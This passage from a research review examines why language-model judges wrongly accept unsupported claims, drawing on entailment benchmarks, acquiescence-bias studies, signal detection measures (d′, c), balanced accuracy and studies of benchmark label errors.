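Z3 did poorly partly because the solver needs working code. After three rounds of repairs, 28.7% of Llama's outputs and 23.6% of DeepSeek's were still unusable, compared with none of Claude's. Another reason is that Z3 checks the translation, which may be wrong. If the translation omits something that any reader would accept as part of the meaning, Z3 returns neutral and the judge rejects a claim it should accept.

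Translating the text into logical formulas can also reintroduce the unstated assumption. In one example, the premise requires a party to return materials on request, and the hypothesis is that the recipient may keep some information afterwards. The model's formulas included permissions and duties that outlast the agreement, none of which came from the clause. A solver that starts from invented formulas will correctly derive conclusions that the contract doesn't support.

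Wang and colleagues also compared the solver output that the models predicted with Z3's actual output on the same formulas. The models often predicted entailment or contradiction when Z3 returned neutral, which the researchers call *scope laundering*. The share ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen, though Qwen's figure falls to 28.6% when unusable code is excluded. The models were evidently still reasoning informally and presenting the result as logic. That is a serious fault in an audit trail, but it doesn't always make the label wrong. Claude's informal answers were more accurate than Z3's, presumably because they sometimes restored meaning that the translation had lost.

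### Reports taken as facts

A premise may report that somebody said, hoped or suspected something. To conclude that it is true, a judge has to assume that the person was right. This is another unstated assumption, and people rarely make it when asked to judge entailment.

Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, tested whether models accept a claim that the premise leaves open. In one test, they added adverbs such as "allegedly", "supposedly" and "probably" to a sentence and asked whether the sentence without the adverb followed. In the other, they placed sentences after verbs such as "hope", "think" and "suspect". For example, the premise says somebody thinks that a woman planted blue and purple pansies, and the hypothesis is that she planted pansies. The right answer is always "neutral", so the share of "entailment" answers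 is the false support rate.

| "Entailment" answers (%) | People | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverbs such as "allegedly" | 0.0 | 77.6 | 79.9 | 61.0 | 89.9 |
| "Hope", "think" etc., hypothesis with "someone" or "something" | 0.0 | 51.0 | 56.7 | 97.0 | 29.7 |
| "Hope", "think" etc., more general hypothesis (pansies) | 1.0 | 28.8 | 60.2 | 44.0 | 34.4 |

The version of GPT-4 in the table accepted 97% of hypotheses like the one about the birth, compared with 100% without the verb. On the pansy type, ChatGPT's share of "entailment" answers rose from 43.0% to 60.2% when the premise began with words like "I think". The share was similar, 55.7%, after expressions such as "realize", which do commit the speaker to what follows. Apparently ChatGPT treated both kinds of verb as a sign of entailment. GPT-4 distinguished them better on these pairs. Its share fell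 from 70% to 44% after "think" but was 71% after "realize".

Word overlap doesn't seem to explain the errors. Adding a verb such as "hope" to the premise reduces its overlap with the hypothesis, yet GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT accepted more hypotheses after the change. When Basmov and colleagues asked ChatGPT to reason step by step, it answered "entailment" less often both after verbs like "hope", which don't imply that what follows is true, and after verbs like "realize", which do. It therefore improved on "hope" and got worse on "realize".

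These models are old, and the newer evidence is less complete. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*, which contains the example of the girl accused of stealing, describes a second case. Robin knows that Kai wants her to like an outfit, so she says she loves it. The language model listed "Robin loves outfit" as a fact, and a separate entailment classifier classified this as entailed, though the sentence strongly suggests that Robin was being polite. The classifier also treated a man's anticipation of cold weather on a trip as entailing that he experienced it. The paper treats these as recurring patterns but doesn't report how often they occur, and its language models, GPT-4o mini and Mistral Large 2, date from 2024.

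*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) measures how far models' probability estimates move when they are given a piece of information, with and without "Someone said that" in front of it. Adding those words reduced the movement by only about 5% to 25%. If a plain statement raised a probability by 20 points, for instance, the same statement as hearsay would still raise it by 15 to 19. Some movement is reasonable, since a report is evidence, but the speaker was unknown. A model that discounts hearsay this little when judging entailment will probably treat many reports as established.

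Models also confuse a report with its content in other tasks. According to *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026), a model asked to confirm what a user believes tends to check whether the belief is true instead. Adding one instruction corrected much of this, so the models can tell the two questions apart when directed to. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a similar confusion in a judge evaluating models that worked together. The judge counted against them errors that they had only reported in a teammate's work.

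A model that checks summaries may have the same weakness as the model that wrote them. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) found that models answering questions about documents seldom invented facts or numbers, but did turn attributed opinions into plain statements. If a source has "the minister said the scheme was a success" and the summary has "the scheme was a success", a judge that ignores the attribution will find every word of the summary in the source and may accept it as supported.

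### Does ordinary language allow the step?

Some of these judgements are arguably not errors, because people leave things out when they communicate, and a reader who doesn't fill the gaps misunderstands them. If a colleague asks whether you want to go out later and you answer that you could do with a stiff drink, you have accepted. On this view, a judge that answers "entailed" is reading the text as people normally would, and the strict label departs from ordinary reading.

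Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025) built a dataset around this idea in *Entailed Between the Lines*. The dataset divides entailment into *explicit*, which follows from the words and grammar, and *implied*, which needs a further step such as world knowledge or a convention of conversation. The stiff drink is one of their examples of implied entailment. In another, a shopper curses himself for forgetting his bag and tells the cashier that he needs to buy one. The explicit entailment is that he needs to buy a bag, and the implied one is that the shop doesn't give bags away. The statement that the cashier is middle-aged is neutral.

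People applied these labels fairly consistently. Three annotators labelled each of 200 pairs, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.711, and the majority label matched the dataset's for 93.5% of pairs. However, the annotators were the paper's six authors, who had practised together, and the model Gemini-Pro had written the hypotheses. Havaldar and colleagues accept that readers from other cultures might disagree about some of the implications.

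By this standard, some models are too strict. Classifiers trained on SNLI or MultiNLI recognised over 94% of the explicit entailments but only 50% to 53% of the implied ones. Larger models given eight worked examples also had trouble with implied entailments. GPT-4o labelled 60.8% of them correctly, compared with 74.9% of the whole dataset. The 60.8% figure is harder to interpret because labelling an implied entailment as explicit also counts as a mistake, so GPT-4o might have accepted most of these hypotheses and only misjudged how directly the text supported them.

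*Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* also found models that were stricter than people. Mistral Large 2 and GPT-4o mini listed what they could infer from 30 short texts and then discarded the inferences they considered unsupported. Of the statements about social situations that both Mistral and people rated, Mistral discarded about 22%, while people called 7% wrong. GPT-4o mini was also too strict on the social texts. On shorter, more factual texts, neither model differed significantly from people. Students rated the social texts and paid online workers rated the factual ones, so the kind of text may not fully explain the difference in results.

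The way models learn may encourage them to accept what a text implies. In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested a theory that speakers avoid repeating what they have already implied. If so, a sentence entailed by the previous one should be an unlikely continuation. On most datasets, however, models gave entailed sentences relatively high probability. People sometimes spell out what they have just implied, for instance when they explain or sum up. A model could therefore learn to treat a sentence's likelihood as a sign that it is entailed. This would make the model lenient towards plausible additions, which are also likely continuations, but nobody has tested this link in a model that judges entailment.

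### People and models on the same pairs

If filling gaps is normal reading, people should do it about as often as models. *Are Machines Better at Complex Reasoning?* (Sanyal, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) allows a rough comparison. People and GPT-4 judged whether the premise supported the hypothesis in the same 1,000 pairs, 100 from each of ten datasets. The average macro-F1 was 0.73 for people and 0.75 for GPT-4.

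They then examined 400 pairs from the four datasets where people and GPT-4 differed most. About 30% lacked a piece of general knowledge that the inference needed. In one of their pairs of this kind, the premise describes Brian De Palma as a film director and screenwriter, and the hypothesis calls him an award-winning screenwriter. Another 25% or so lacked information specific to the people or events in the passage, which nobody could have known.

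People and GPT-4 scored about equally on each kind, and both did worse on the second. Sanyal and colleagues conclude that people, like models, tend to invent missing details about a particular situation. People were better at noticing these gaps in short social scenes, while GPT-4 was better in longer, stranger stories.

Two features of the study weaken that conclusion. First, the human annotators could answer that a premise "partially supports" a hypothesis, which the instructions defined as giving some but not all of the needed information. The researchers counted this answer as full support, so some people who noticed a missing step were recorded as having filled it in. Second, half of the datasets came from reading-comprehension questions, where the "supported" hypothesis is the correct answer to the question. Sometimes that answer is only the most likely one. In one example, a camper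 who has heard a frightening ghost story will "want to run screaming", while the alternative, that she will cry, counts as unsupported. A strict reader would reject both hypotheses and be marked wrong on the first.

The comparison suggests that gap-filling is not peculiar to machines. But the objection from ordinary language doesn't excuse every case. When Basmov and colleagues asked people about sentences with "allegedly" or "I hope", almost nobody answered "entailment", while the models often did. Readers who would equate the two purposes in the contract do not conclude that a girl accused of stealing is a thief. Taking a report as fact is therefore an error under either standard, which makes it a fairer test of a judge than pairs on which careful people disagree.

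### When to use which standard

For the other cases, the choice depends on who will rely on the answer and whether they can see the assumption. Readers expect to find a cited claim in the source. If the claim also needs a fact about how conferences or contracts usually work, they can't tell which part came from the source, so the strict standard suits citations. It also suits any text an opponent may read in bad faith. A firm that used the merger accounts could point out that the agreement never stated a purpose, and "everyone would assume it did" might be a weak reply.

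A reader-based standard is better when the aim is to recover what somebody meant. A program that handles messages should treat the reply about a stiff drink as a yes. A summary of the conversation that reported only the literal words would leave out what Alicia meant, and a judge that rejected "Alicia wants to go out" would penalise a summary for including it.

Contracts can call for either a strict reading or one that includes unstated assumptions. Lawyers read them against a background of unstated rules. Wang and colleagues note, for example, that people take contractual duties to exclude illegal acts even if the contract doesn't mention them. Anyone working out a contract's legal effect needs those rules, because very little follows from the text alone. But checking whether a particular protection is written down requires a strict reading, so that it can be added before signing if it's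 missing.

A judge could also report the assumption instead of silently accepting or rejecting it. Havaldar and colleagues argue that checks on summaries and citations would benefit from separate labels for explicit and implied entailment. For contracts, Wang and colleagues suggest going further by having a solver find the smallest set of assumptions that would turn a neutral label into entailment or contradiction, then asking a lawyer whether those assumptions hold. For the purpose clause, the lawyer would only have to say whether the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, which anyone with the full contract could check in a minute.

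## Whether models simply lean towards yes

Explanations based on memory, belief and unstated assumptions all make false support depend on the content of a claim. A simpler explanation is that models tend to answer yes whatever the content. Survey researchers call this tendency in people *acquiescence bias*. A model with a strong acquiescence bias would accept almost any claim about Maria, including that she attended a medical conference.

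### Changing the wording of the question

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for this bias in five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o. The nine tasks all used legal texts and had two possible answers. Seven were in English, one was in German and one in Polish. Two of the English tasks were inference tasks made from ContractNLI, the collection of non-disclosure agreements. Braun put every question in five ways. If the task was to decide whether a clause is valid, they would be:

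- neutral: what kind of clause is this, valid or void?
- yes/no: is this clause valid?
- agreement: do you agree that this clause is valid?
- negated agreement: don't you agree that this clause is valid?
- disagreement: do you disagree that this clause is valid?

A model with acquiescence bias should choose "valid" more often when the question invites a yes. In English, all five models instead answered "no" to the yes/no questions more often than they chose the equivalent answer to the neutral ones. The increase was 31% in Llama 3.3 70B and reached 203% in Mistral Small. German and Polish showed no clear pattern. In German, the change ranged from a 24% fall in GPT-4o to a 220% rise in Mistral Small.

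Four of the five models also appeared to say "no" more often in English when Braun asked whether they disagreed, even though "no" then meant accepting the statement. Braun concludes that models lean towards the word "no", whatever it means in context.

The results do count against acquiescence, but they are weaker evidence of a lean towards "no" than they appear. In every model, at least 72% of the rise in "no" answers comes from a single task, which asks whether a contract clause caps a party's liability. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, "no" answers fell across the other tasks combined. GPT-4o gave 1,113 on those tasks, down from 1,245 equivalent answers to the neutral questions. The neutral version of the liability question offered "Cap" and "Uncapped", and neither word fits a clause about something else. GPT-4o chose "Cap" for 1,226 of the 1,246 clauses, though only half of them were caps.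 In the yes/no version, it could simply answer "no" for clauses that were not caps.

A consistent model would answer "no" to the disagreement questions as often as it had chosen the first option in the neutral version. GPT-4o had chosen the first option 2,129 times but answered "no" only 1,476 times, and the other four models also fell short. The apparent rise comes from comparing those 1,476 answers with the 1,265 times GPT-4o had chosen the *second* option.

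On the two inference tasks, the models seem to have ignored the word "disagree" and answered the plain yes/no question. Their accuracy was 85% to 98% with the yes/no wording and 4% to 33% with the "disagree" wording. On one of these tasks, GPT-4o answered "no" to 92 of 109 yes/no questions and to 87 of the "disagree" questions.

Those two tasks are also the closest to checking a claim against a source. With the yes/no wording, the five models accepted only 1% to 9% of the unsupported hypotheses and rejected 11% to 31% of the supported ones, so if anything they were too strict. Asking "do you agree" instead made little difference. But together the tasks have only 191 examples and two hypotheses, and many of the unsupported pairs were probably easy because the clause dealt with another subject.

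Braun tried only one prompt for each wording and asked for one-word answers about legal texts, so the results may not carry over to a judge that reasons first or reads news articles. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, found a similar lean in 12 open models, which moderately favoured "No" on yes/no questions about arithmetic, short stories and everyday knowledge. On SNLI and MultiNLI, where the models answered with a digit, they strongly favoured 1. The printed prompt defines 1 as neutral, but the description of the method gives the digits in another order, so it is uncertain which label the models favoured.

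Bhatt and Ivanova also calculated a correction for each model's lean and tested it on other models in the same family and with other prompts. It kept most of its benefit in only about 10% of each kind of transfer. A model's lean with one prompt is therefore weak evidence of its lean with another.

### Judges that accept too much

Studies of models that grade other models' work usually find the opposite lean, often called *agreeableness*. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback on 366 faulty programs by school students. Human experts had marked each piece of feedback as valid or invalid. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback, but also over 75% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so overall accuracy was high despite this leniency.

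Judges of other material can be even more lenient. According to *ChartJudgeBench* (2026), one judge of chart-drawing programs accepted 98.1% of the good programs and 90.6% of the bad ones.

Other studies report only how judges' errors split between wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. In *OSReward* (2026), models judging computer-use agents accepted failed work three times as often as they rejected successful work. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60% to 65% of the errors by the best small judges were acceptances of wrong answers. These figures are weaker evidence of a lean towards yes, because a test set with more bad outputs gives a judge more opportunities to accept one.

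Some of this leniency also has a more specific cause than a general tendency to say yes. The judges in *OSReward* relied much more on the agent's own account than on the screenshots, so they missed failed runs that ended with a claim of success. *VakyArth* (2026) reports that models labelled 53.8% of contradictions as entailment because they read figurative sentences literally.

Some judges lean towards rejection instead. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models wrote programs to check the work of agents, and every model's programs were worse at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones. The programs accepted between 21% and 70% of valid solutions. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) reports that strict entailment judges recognised only 25% of the claims that the citations supported.

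### Separating discrimination from the threshold

A judge may have a high false support rate because it cannot tell supported claims from unsupported ones, or because it tells them apart fairly well but accepts claims on too little evidence. Signal detection theory separates these two causes.

The theory assumes that every claim produces some impression of support in the judge, and that the judge accepts the claim if the impression is stronger than a threshold. Supported claims produce stronger impressions on average, but the two groups overlap. If the impressions in each group follow bell curves of the same width, two numbers describe the judge:

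d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false support rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false support rate)]

The hit rate, also called recall, is the share of supported hypotheses that the judge accepts. The function z turns a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) = 0, z(84%) ≈ 1 and z(16%) ≈ −1. The measure d′ describes discrimination as the distance between the averages of the two groups, and is 0 for a judge that can't tell them apart. The measure c is how far the threshold lies from the midpoint between the groups. It is negative for a lenient judge and positive for a strict one. If a rate is exactly 0 or 100%, z is infinite, so researchers usually add 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of items before calculating the rate.

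The results that McKenna and colleagues obtained by changing the names in sentence pairs make a good example. They published precision and recall, but half of the pairs were entailed, so the false support rate follows:

false support rate = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

With the original names, GPT-3.5 had a precision of 62.4% and a recall of 92.3%. Its false support rate was therefore 0.923 × 0.376 ÷ 0.624, or about 56%. Since z(0.923) is 1.43 and z(0.556) is 0.14, d′ is about 1.3 and c is about −0.8.

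| Model and names | Hit rate (%) | False support (%) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, original names | 92.3 | 55.6 | 1.28 | −0.78 |
| GPT-3.5, rare names | 66.5 | 35.0 | 0.81 | −0.02 |
| GPT-3.5, common names | 55.3 | 25.1 | 0.81 | +0.27 |
| PaLM-540B, original names | 76.2 | 28.5 | 1.28 | −0.07 |
| LLaMA-65B, original names | 68.4 | 33.7 | 0.90 | −0.03 |

GPT-3.5 and PaLM were equally good at telling supported hypotheses from unsupported ones on the original pairs, but GPT-3.5 accepted about twice as many unsupported hypotheses because its threshold for answering yes was lower. PaLM and LLaMA had little bias towards yes or no, so the cause of GPT-3.5's leniency is not common to all language models. Of the three, only GPT-3.5 had been trained to follow instructions and produce answers that raters prefer. That training could be the reason, but the models differed in too many other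 ways to be sure.

When common names were put into unfamiliar pairings, GPT-3.5 went from lenient to slightly strict and became worse at telling entailed pairs from the rest. If only its threshold for answering yes had moved, it would have accepted about 65% of the entailed pairs and 18% of the others, but it accepted 55% and 25%. Familiar content had therefore made it more likely to answer yes and also helped it discriminate, presumably because what it had memorised often matched the right answer.

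The table also qualifies the earlier finding that common names harm performance more than rare ones. GPT-3.5 discriminated equally well with both but accepted fewer pairs with common names. The same calculation for LLaMA and PaLM gives nearly the same result. Facts a model has learned about a common name may make it less likely to accept a pair, but they don't seem to make it worse at judging the predicates.

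The bell curves may not have the same width. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested three models on factual questions and found that the curve for true signals was wider in all three. If the same holds for entailment, a stricter threshold would raise d′ as calculated here, even if discrimination didn't change. GPT-3.5's d′ fell as its threshold became stricter, so this difference in width can't explain the fall and may hide part of it.

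### Strict judges are not always better judges

Among the agreeable judges that Jain and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro looked like an exception because it caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback, while most caught less than 25%. But it accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. Its d′ was about 1.1, which is also the d′ of a judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback and catches 25% of invalid feedback. Compared with such a judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a stricter threshold for accepting feedback but was no better at telling valid feedback from invalid.

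Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C²-Faith*, give a clearer example of excessive strictness. They took 450 mathematical solutions in which people had approved every step, and had a model replace one step in each with a plausible version that didn't follow from the earlier steps. Three judges were shown the earlier steps and decided whether the altered step followed. They also judged the original step, which shows how often they rejected good reasoning. The last two columns are calculated from the judges' answers.

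| Judge | False support (%) | Over-rejection (%) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 17.3 | 11.4 | 2.15 | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.3 | 29.6 | 2.15 | +0.54 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 10.4 | 2.66 | +0.07 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most bad steps, so it would have ranked first on a test made up entirely of altered steps. But it also rejected nearly three in ten good steps, and it was no better at telling good steps from bad than GPT-4.1, which had the highest false support rate. Only o4-mini did this better than those two models.

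The same judges became much stricter when they had to find the faulty step in a whole solution. They reported an error in 40% to 55% of the solutions that had none, perhaps because each extra step is another chance for a false alarm. Yet they were too generous when asked to score how complete a solution was, from 0 to 4. After Mittal and Arike removed 70% of the steps from the middle of the solutions, the judges' average scores were still between 2.9 and 3.3, compared with a reference average of 2.2. The reference scores are not a human standard, because they came from GPT-4.1, which was shown the missing steps. Still, a single lean towards yes or no would not lead the same judges to report errors in sound solutions and also overlook large gaps in incomplete ones.

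### How much a lean can explain

Instructions can move a model's threshold for saying yes a long way. In an experiment described in *Represented but misread* (2026), models had to recognise AI-written texts. When the prompt put the share of these texts at 80% instead of 20%, the threshold, c, moved by 1.19 on average, while discriminability, d′, changed by only 0.14. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) obtained a similar result for refusals of harmful requests in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. Clearer instructions made their 13 models more likely to refuse, but did not reliably make them better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Neither study tested entailment, but they suggest that part of what looks like a model's own tendency to agree comes from the prompt.

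A general lean towards yes would make a judge more willing to accept every kind of unsupported claim. It can't explain why GPT-4o accepted about half of the true additions to news summaries but at most 5.6% of the false ones. That difference has to come from how the model judged the content of the additions.

Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, found a similar difference on 3,396 claims about decisions of New York's highest court. Seven models, given the full text of each decision, together accepted 97.8% of the supported claims, 15.4% of the claims that the decision didn't address, and 4.3% of those that it contradicted. Of the claims that the decision didn't address, the hardest to recognise as unsupported were those that introduced a relevant precedent the decision never cited.

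The differences between the models also don't fit a simple lean towards yes. If the models differed only in how readily they said yes, the one that accepted the most absent claims would also accept the most supported ones. Llama 3.3 70B accepted by far the most absent claims, 48.8%, but the fewest supported ones, 89%. Gemini 3 Flash accepted 3.7% of the absent claims and almost all of the supported ones.

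Judges may accept claims that are absent from the source because they look for a conflict with it and find none. *JuryProbe* (2026) reports that a panel of judges with a reference text accepted all 300 correct claims, but also accepted 42 of 300 claims containing additions that were absent from the reference. A panel without the reference had rejected many of those additions. Having the reference apparently made the judges more lenient, because nothing in it contradicted the additions.

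Signal detection gives a rough estimate of how much of a lenient judge's false support comes from a lean towards yes. With the same discrimination but a threshold at the midpoint, GPT-3.5's false support rate on the original sentence pairs would have fallen from 56% to 26%. For Llama 3.3 70B on absent claims about court decisions, the rate would have fallen from 49% to 26%. The lean therefore accounts for about half of the false support in these two cases. Removing it would also reduce the share of supported claims that each model accepts to about 74%.

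Even that half depends on the task rather than reflecting a fixed preference for yes. On the two contract tasks that Braun used, the same Llama 3.3 70B accepted under 2% of the unsupported hypotheses and rejected 26% of the supported ones. This gives a c of about +0.8, compared with −0.6 for the absent claims about court decisions, or −0.2 if contradicted claims count too. Because the lean can change sign between tasks, a correction for it has to be estimated from claims like those the judge will check.

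## Measuring how reliable a judge is

Estimating a judge's reliability, including its lean, requires running it on labelled claims and counting the errors. The result can mislead if the score doesn't show which kinds of errors the judge makes, or if the labels are wrong.

### Two judges with the same accuracy

Call the judge from the earlier example judge A. It wrongly rejected 6 of 150 supported claims and accepted 20 of 50 unsupported ones. Suppose judge B also makes 26 errors on these claims but rejects 24 supported ones and accepts only 2 unsupported ones.

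| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87% | 87% |
| False support rate | 40% | 4% |
| Over-rejection rate | 4% | 16% |
| F1 for "supported" | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| F1 for "unsupported" | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Balanced accuracy | 78% | 90% |

Judge A accepts ten times as many unsupported claims as the other judge, but accuracy doesn't show this. F1 doesn't reliably show it either, because which judge scores higher depends on the label. F1 for a label is twice the number of correct answers with that label, divided by that doubled number plus all of the judge's errors. Both judges make 26 errors, so the one that accepts more supported claims, judge A, has the higher F1 for "supported".

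Real judges differ in the same way. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, compared a small model trained for the task with a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet on RAGTruth, a set of answers based on web pages. The small model had higher accuracy (87% against 81%) and a higher F1 for flawed answers, meaning those with unsupported or contradicted content (0.67 against 0.62). But it missed 30% of the flawed answers, while Claude missed 14%. The scores imply that the small model wrongly flagged about 9% of the good answers and Claude about 21%. Because good answers outnumbered flawed ones by more than four to one, these false alarms brought Claude's accuracy and F1 below the small model's.

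Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, propose a score that doesn't depend on the mix of labels. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the supported claims that the judge accepts and the unsupported claims that it rejects. Their argument concerns the use of a judge to compare two systems, such as two summarizers. If a share x of a system's claims is supported, a judge with over-rejection rate r and false support rate f will accept a share

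y = (1 − r)x + f(1 − x)

If the second system's share of supported claims is higher by Δx, the judge reports a difference of

Δy = (1 − r − f)Δx

The factor 1 − r − f is called Youden's J, and balanced accuracy is (J + 1) ÷ 2. J is 0.56 for judge A and 0.80 for judge B, so a true gap of 10 points between two systems would appear as 5.6 points with judge A and 8 with judge B. In one of Collot and colleagues' safety-testing cases, accuracy, F1 and macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels) were all higher for a judge that missed 36 of 83 violations than for one that missed 20, but balanced accuracy was higher for the second judge.

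Balanced accuracy still doesn't show a judge's false support rate, because it weights both kinds of error equally. If judge B's error rates were swapped, its balanced accuracy would stay at 90%, but it would accept four times as many unsupported claims. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, found nearly this swap between two judges. They tested five judges on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets of claims and source documents with human labels. On one of them, ExpertQA, GPT-4 Turbo and a small trained checker called MiniCheck-7B had the same balanced accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo had a false support rate of 47% and an over-rejection rate of 32%, and MiniCheck's rates were nearly the reverse.

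The two judges also flagged different claims. Godbole and Jia divided the collection into 14 parts, and in five of them, fewer than half of the claims flagged by at least one judge were flagged by both. A developer looking for a system's mistakes would therefore see a different set depending on which judge they used.

Judges with similar balanced accuracy can also err in opposite directions when estimating how often a system makes unsupported claims. On a set of dialogue summaries, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated one system's rate by 12.9 points, while two smaller judges overestimated the systems' rates. For whole summaries, which count as unsupported if any claim in them is, GPT-4 Turbo's largest underestimate was 29.8 points. Adjusting a judge's threshold to maximise balanced accuracy doesn't fix this, and on news summaries from RAGTruth it raised MiniCheck's average misestimate from 3.9 points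 to 14.8. Godbole and Jia recommend reporting the two error rates separately, which is better when one error matters more than the other.

They also found that judges are more likely to accept an unsupported claim when its wording is close to the source's. In the datasets of summaries and long answers, judges caught only about half of the unsupported claims that shared the most two-word sequences with the source. An example is a claim that copies its source and adds the word "medical". A test set in which most unsupported claims are worded very differently from their sources will therefore make a judge look more reliable than it is.

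### When the labels are wrong

Godbole and Jia stated that they assumed the human labels were accurate. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) checked that assumption in *Verifying the Verifiers*. They drew on 14 benchmarks: the 11 in LLM-AggreFact and three others that cover scientific claims, claims that combine several documents, and claims about tables and other complex sources. They first had a model discard about 42% of the items because their statements could not be checked without more context, such as "This is not considered overpopulation". They then dropped statements copied almost word for word from the source and balanced the labels, which left 1,749 items.

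Reading every item would have taken too long, so the researchers used models to find labels that might be wrong. Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judged every item, and at least one of them disagreed with the human label on 40% of the items. Another model then graded the reasoning behind those judgements for completeness, coherence and soundness. Two of the researchers examined the 344 items where the reasoning passed all three checks, spending about four minutes on each.

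They concluded that 117 items (6.7% of the full set) had the wrong label and that 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous. The model was wrong on the other 68. Its most common error on those 68, at 47%, was missing a detail in the statement, as when a judge overlooks "medical".

An item counted as ambiguous if the annotators saw a debatable point or could not agree. In one such item, a betting company deletes an offensive tweet, and its spokesperson says that it was a joke and "no offense was meant". The summary says that the company apologised, which is true only on a generous reading of "apologise". In about 38% of the ambiguous items the document was incomplete or indirect, in 30% the wording could be read in more than one way, and in 20% the reader needed outside knowledge, such as that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United. Most of the rest involved rounding.

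Most of the corrections changed a label from unsupported to supported. The number of supported items rose by 21 even though the researchers removed the ambiguous items, which implies that at least 69 of the 117 wrong labels changed in this direction. The change was largest in AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries, where unsupported items fell from 47 to 21 and supported ones rose from 47 to 62, with 12 classed as ambiguous. At least 14 of the original 47 unsupported items must therefore have been supported. A judge that correctly labelled all of these as supported would have had an apparent false support rate of at least 30% on the old labels.

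ExpertQA, where GPT-4 Turbo had the 47% false support rate, has the same problem. The number of unsupported items in Seo and colleagues' sample from it fell from 50 to 29. The 47% comes from a different sample, so the two figures can't be combined exactly, but a good part of the apparent false support probably came from wrong or disputed labels.

However, the search was much better at finding wrong "unsupported" labels than wrong "supported" ones. Nobody inspected an item unless at least one of the four models disagreed with its label, so the search missed any plausible addition that the annotator and all four models overlooked. The prompt also told the models to accept statements that the document strongly implies, so they would tend to dispute strict labels more than lenient ones. And the annotators read a model's argument before deciding, which may have swayed them. The study is good evidence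 that some apparent false support is label error, but it can't show how much real false support goes uncounted because of wrong labels. Seo and colleagues warn against applying the combined figure of 16% to the original benchmarks, because they had filtered and balanced the items and inspected only a fifth of them.

### How the corrections changed the rankings

The table gives macro F1 (%) for six of the nine models that Seo and colleagues ranked, with each model's rank in brackets. The clean set has the corrected labels and no ambiguous items. The ambiguous set keeps its original labels.

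| Model | Before correction | Clean set | Ambiguous set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1) | 86.0 (1) | 26.7 (2) |
| MiniCheck-7B | 73.4 (2) | 81.2 (5) | 30.9 (1) |
| o1 | 72.7 (3) | 85.4 (2) | 9.4 (6) |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4) | 82.9 (3) | 8.7 (7) |
| R1-Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7 (5) | 81.7 (4) | 11.1 (4) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 (9) | 67.2 (9) | 13.5 (3) |

On the clean set, every model's score rose, and MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth. Someone choosing a model by its score on the original labels would have preferred MiniCheck to o1, although o1 scores four points higher on the clean set.

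All nine models scored below 33 on the ambiguous set, where coin flips would score between 33 and 50, depending on the mix of labels. The selection method explains this better than inconsistent labelling rules do. An item could enter the set only if a strong model had argued convincingly against its label, and other models with the same prompt would tend to argue the same way. Seo and colleagues suggest instead that the benchmarks apply slightly different rules to unclear cases, but that would pull scores towards chance rather than far below it.

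The same method probably helped the large models on the clean set, since every correction changed an annotator's label to one a model had given. Seo and colleagues did not rank the four models used to select the items, but they did rank o1 and Llama 3.3 70B, which are closely related to those four. MiniCheck's fall may therefore be partly due to the choice of selection models.

Adding nine worked examples to the prompt improved nearly every model, and o1 with these examples had the best score, 88.7. Studies of trained checkers had usually compared them only with models given no examples, which made the trained checkers look better. But the new prompt also required models to reject a statement if any of its information was missing from the document, while the old one had required only strong implication. The share of ambiguous items that o1 accepted fell from about 86% with the old prompt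 to 60% with the new one, so the stricter rule may account for some of the improvement attributed to the examples.

Large models are expensive to run on every claim, so Seo and colleagues also trained a small checker, ClearCheck, from Llama 3.1 8B. Its training data included 25,200 synthetic claims that each combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. The team made unsupported versions by altering details or removing some of the articles. After an article is removed, the claim may well be true but is no longer fully supported. ClearCheck scored 83.8 on the clean set and MiniCheck scored 81.2, with most of the gain on claims that need several steps of reasoning.

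ClearCheck scored higher because it accepted more of the supported claims, but it was no better than MiniCheck at rejecting unsupported ones. Seo and colleagues report F1 for each label, and these scores and the number of items together determine the two error rates. MiniCheck's false support rate is about 15% and its over-rejection rate is about 22%. ClearCheck's rates are about 17% and 15%.

### Labels that share the judge's mistakes

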